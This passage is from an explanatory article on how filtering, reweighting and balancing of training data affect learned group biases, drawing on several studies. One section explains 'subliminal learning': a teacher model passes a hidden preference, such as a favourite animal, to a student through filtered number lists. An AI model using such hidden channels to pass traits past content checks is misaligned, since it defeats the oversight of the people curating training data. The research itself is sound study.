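| Before | 700 | 300 | 70 | 30 | 9.1% |
| After | 665 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 7.8% |

The contingency is still zero, and no negative mentions remain. But B has become rarer relative to A, and rarity can change a model's associations. The filter has also moved the shared rate further from one half, so an estimate that starts at one half must move further to reach it. By the Rule of Succession, the estimated shares of positive mentions were 70.0% for A and 69.6% for B before filtering. After filtering, they are 99.9% and 98.3%, so the gap has grown from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

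A more realistic filter would miss some negative mentions. If it misses a tenth of each group's, 30 remain for A and three for B. Negative mentions then make up 4.3% of A's remaining mentions (30 of 695) and 5.1% of B's (3 of 59). The filter caught negative mentions of both groups equally well, but it discarded a larger share of B's positive mentions, which created a link between group and negativity that the original data did not have.

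### What real filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured how seven filters affect mentions of real people. They took five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, identified the people named in them, and counted the mentions that each filter would remove. They report the results separately for people of Western and "post-colonial" origin, but the table combines the two groups.

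| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock list of mostly sexual words | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
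| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content make women even less visible. All five such filters had this effect, but the overall shift was tiny, at most 0.3 percentage points. The two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

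The quality filters did not make the text less toxic, either. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the proportion of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter.

Shifts that are small on average can be larger in particular contexts. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Removing such passages probably weakens an association between women and pornography, but it also makes women slightly rarer in the data. Some removals are harder to defend, since one of the five most frequent matches for the slur list was the phrase "married to".

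Filters can remove text written by a group as well as text about it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. C4, a widely used collection of web text, exists in two versions, one of them filtered with a block list of offensive words. The filter cut the number of documents classified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by only about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million.

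However, the classification is unreliable. When native speakers checked a sample, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 37% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much genuine African American Language was lost.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to the English associated with white Americans. Because they compared scores, the result shows which texts are more likely to be removed, but not how many a developer would lose at a given cutoff. Annotators also reviewed African American Language texts that the block list had left in. They thought 24.5% of these reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed about which ones no more often than would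 be expected by chance.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) seems to show much larger differences between groups. In this audit, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. The slur list flagged a smaller share of sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than about cisgender people (5.7%).

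These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they show how much of the flagging each filter is responsible for, not how likely a mention of a woman is to be removed. Suppose the word list flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about men and 100 of 10,000 about women, while the other filters flag a further 100 about men and 50 about women. The word list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about men and 67% of those about women, even though it flags 1% of all sentences about each.

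Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the share of mistaken removals in ordinary text could be lower.

### Giving the remaining examples more weight

OpenAI met the same problem in 2022 while preparing DALL·E 2, an image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of an earlier generator, one trained on unfiltered images and one trained with violent and sexual images removed. When given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced mostly men, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

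The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses. This drop seems too small to explain the change in the CEO pictures by itself. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of the pictures of female executives, or the generator may have amplified a small change.

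OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualized contexts more often and that the filters themselves were biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later named the same two causes. The filters were also deliberately strict. They removed about 5% of all the images, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

To undo the shift, OpenAI multiplied each remaining image's contribution to the training loss by a weight. In the example of groups A and B, each of B's 56 remaining mentions would get a weight of 70/56 = 1.25, and each of A's 665 would get a weight of 700/665 = 1.05. The weighted totals would then be 70 for B and 700 for A, which would bring B's share back to 9.1%.

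Hundreds of millions of images do not come sorted into groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. The weight is

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The classifier must not be too accurate, because if it learned exactly which images the filters remove, it would give every remaining image the same probability and therefore the same weight. A less accurate classifier detects only that a broad kind of image has become rarer, and so raises the weight of the remaining images of that kind.

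The weights cut the drop in the frequency of "woman" from 14% to 1%, and left "man" 1% more frequent than before filtering. Further training with the weights made the filtered generator behave much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

OpenAI wanted only to undo the damage from filtering, so success meant returning to a generator that still showed mostly male CEOs. Reweighting also adds no information. It counts B's 56 mentions as 70, which gives anything unusual about them more influence. Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting did little to help the rarest group in networks large enough to fit every training example.

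### Is it better to keep some toxic text?

A model that has seen hardly any toxic text may be harder to correct later. To test this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*) trained versions of OLMo with one billion weights on C4 and text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, varied the share of 4chan text from zero to 25%, and trained each version twice.

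They then compared several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 demographic groups.

| Later treatment | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
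| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model, which agrees with the BabyLM result. After every treatment, it was less toxic. Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity score but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Even with weak steering, though, it was both less toxic and better at predicting text than the C4 model with medium steering.

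Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks represent rare concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than separate directions for its internal activity, so some concepts must overlap. In a small simulation with four dimensions and 12 patterns, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with another, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common. This resembles Merullo and colleagues' finding that models represent frequently mentioned facts in a simpler form. If toxicity has its own direction, steering can push a model away from toxicity without disturbing much else.

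Steered models were least toxic when 10% of their training data came from 4chan, and more toxic when the share was higher. The best share could be different for larger models.

The study measured toxic language, not associations between groups and traits. A model can avoid insults and still portray engineers as men and nurses as women. The results are a reason to judge a filter by testing the model after all its training, but they do not show that training on prejudiced text makes stereotypes easier to remove.

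### When harmless data carry a signal

Some training data would pass any content filter and still transmit a preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found this in *Subliminal Learning*, using pairs of language models, a teacher and a student. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. After fine-tuning on the remaining lists, the student named the teacher's favourite animal more often, although it had never seen the teacher's instructions.

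The effect generally requires both models to start from the same weights. A linear model shows why. Let its output for any question be the product of its weights and a vector that represents the question, and call the vectors for the animal question and the number task x and z. Suppose one training step on the animal question has changed the teacher's weights by c × x. Its output on the number task then changes by c × (x · z), where the dot stands for multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A student that starts from the old weights and takes a step of size η toward the teacher's numbers changes its own weights by η × c × (x · z) × z. Its answer to the animal question therefore changes by

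η × c × (x · z)²

The square cannot be negative, so the student's answer moves in the same direction as the teacher's, or not at all if the two vectors do not overlap. If the student had started from different weights, it would also have to correct many unrelated differences between the two models, and those corrections could outweigh the signal. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks that take one sufficiently small step.

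In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) later found that the effect also depends on how the student learns. They varied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two narrow tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

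In one experiment, the teacher model had a preference for wolves, and the student was a version of Qwen 2.5. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. During fine-tuning, each list of numbers followed Qwen's standard introduction, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud.

| Rank | Answers with "wolf", same introduction | Answers with "wolf", no introduction |
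|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The transfer was strongest at a medium LoRA rank and nearly vanished when the introduction was missing from the test. It disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. The results differed for other preferences. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a liking for dolphins did not transfer. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

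Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree that subliminal learning is usually absent when all the weights can change freely, but they also produced it by explicitly penalizing changes to the student, so the cause seems to be broader than LoRA. They suggest that when a student can change only a little, adopting the teacher's preference may be the simplest way to reproduce the numbers.

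Gathering more data, as is often advised, weakens accidental links because they point in different directions in different random samples. But Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthened the hidden transfer. Every list from the same teacher carries a trace of the same preference, so more lists reinforce it.

A stereotype connects a group with a trait, so it is doubtful that it would transfer as easily as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method transferred even simple preferences in only one of four models. The method failed to transfer the claim that AI is superior to humans, which also relates two things. But the paper proposes a stronger method, so the failure may not be a general limit.

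In subliminal learning, the student picks up a preference the teacher already had, rather than inventing one, from numbers that only look neutral. A content filter cannot detect this preference in the numbers, and there are no groups or labels to balance. One countermeasure is to leave out of training the few digits on which teacher and student would make different predictions. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who identified those digits and found that the effect disappeared when the student's training skipped them.

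### Balancing what the data say about each group

In the BabyLM corpus, words for men are twice as common as words for women. Trhlik and colleagues balanced the corpus by counterfactual augmentation, adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. For a sentence about a male doctor, for example, they added the same sentence about a female doctor. This made the corpus 59% larger and removed any link between gender and the rest of the sentence for the gendered words on their list.

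The model's bias grew much less during training on the augmented corpus than on the original. To check whether the extra text alone caused this difference, the researchers instead duplicated an equal number of random sentences, and bias fell only slightly. Four runs on the augmented corpus with different random seeds gave similar results.

A more elaborate method, in which a second language model randomly changed the gender or race of people in the corpus, reduced bias further. The model trained on the rewritten corpus was also slightly better at language than one trained on the original. Trhlik and colleagues think the rewriting helped because it covered more attributes and varied the wording.

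Neither method brought bias to zero, but the remaining bias may still have come from the data. The tests cover several kinds of stereotype, and reversing gender leaves those about religion or nationality in place. A list of word pairs also misses subtler clues to a person's gender, such as hobbies or clothes.

Such clues can make balancing fail even when the counts match exactly. Suppose a training set has 400 pictures of people at home, and nobody has labelled the children in them.

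| | Pictures | With a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Women not cooking | 100 | 30 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 20 |
| Men not cooking | 100 | 10 |

These data are balanced, so gender and cooking are unrelated. But 80 of the 120 pictures with a child show cooking, compared with 120 of the 280 without one. A network that recognizes children more easily than cooking might label a picture "cooking" whenever it contains a child. It would be right 60% of the time, but it would label 45% of the women and 15% of the men as cooking, a gap of 30 percentage points despite the balanced data.

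*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) found this kind of problem in practice. The researchers measured leakage, their term for how well a separate classifier can guess a person's gender from a picture's labels. In the example, the classifier can be right only 50% of the time from the true labels, but 65% of the time from the network's labels, by guessing "woman" for cooking and "man" otherwise. Wang and colleagues selected pictures so that each label occurred about equally often with men and women. The predictions of models trained on these pictures still revealed more about gender than the true labels did, even after allowing for the models' errors. The difference was about as large as with unbalanced data.

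Unlabelled objects and backgrounds could explain this. Wang and colleagues had more success changing the training itself. They trained a second network to detect gender from the first network's internal activity, and trained the first to make that detection difficult. This reduced the exaggeration but modestly lowered accuracy.

Balancing every possible clue is not feasible. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion, so most combinations would have no pictures.

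In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues tested balancing on a larger scale with models that learn to match images with captions. Their algorithm adjusts the data to equalize how often groups appear and to remove links between groups and attributes such as occupations. Fine-tuning on the adjusted data corrected a model's tendency to favour one group overall, but was less effective against links between groups and occupations. Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying images, but could make them worse at finding the right image or caption.

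Training on equal numbers from each group does not guarantee equal performance either. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) studies methods that compress a large training set into a small artificial one. Models trained on the small set can do worse for some demographic groups. Sampling the groups equally solves only part of this problem, because groups also differ in the patterns that the compression has to preserve.

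Discarding examples to balance a dataset may also strengthen other associations that nobody has measured, because chance correlations are stronger in smaller samples. With a tenth of the examples, the strongest chance correlation is typically about three times as large. Discarding data can still be worthwhile when the association being removed is strong, as it was in Sagawa and colleagues' photographs of blond celebrities.

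### What each remedy can reach

The remedies act on different causes, and neither acts on all of them.

| Cause of the association | Filtering | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced statements | Removes those it recognizes | Offsets links between the variables someone counted |
| Unequal group sizes | Can make them worse | Removes the cause if the groups become equal |
| Exaggeration of a link in the data | Helps if it weakens that link | Helps if the model has no other clue to the group |
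| Chance links in a small sample | Can strengthen them by removing data | Removes a counted link, but discarding data can strengthen others |
| Unlabelled stand-ins for a group | Leaves most of them | Leaves most of them |
| Hidden signals from a biased model | Misses them | Misses them |

Balancing is most useful against effects of group size. If the groups in the 1976 table were equal in size, a logistic model's predictions for the two groups would move together, and a penalty on large weights would shrink both by the same amount. Equal groups also remove the basis for a pseudocontingency, because neither group is more common. Balancing the groups has these effects even if good and bad behaviour are not equally common.

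When a model exaggerates a link because it always outputs the most likely answer, developers can also leave the data as they are and change the rule that turns probabilities into answers. If the link exists in the world, this may be better than training on data that misrepresent it.

Filtering and balancing the data can't remove some other causes of bias. A language model that imitates the biases psychologists have reported in people may have learned them from textbooks, which are neither toxic nor low-quality. A model that gathers its own evidence can start from perfectly balanced training data and still create an unbalanced sample through its choices. In the hiring game, a diversity bonus made models spread their choices more evenly because it changed the reward for each choice, which adjusting the training data does not do.
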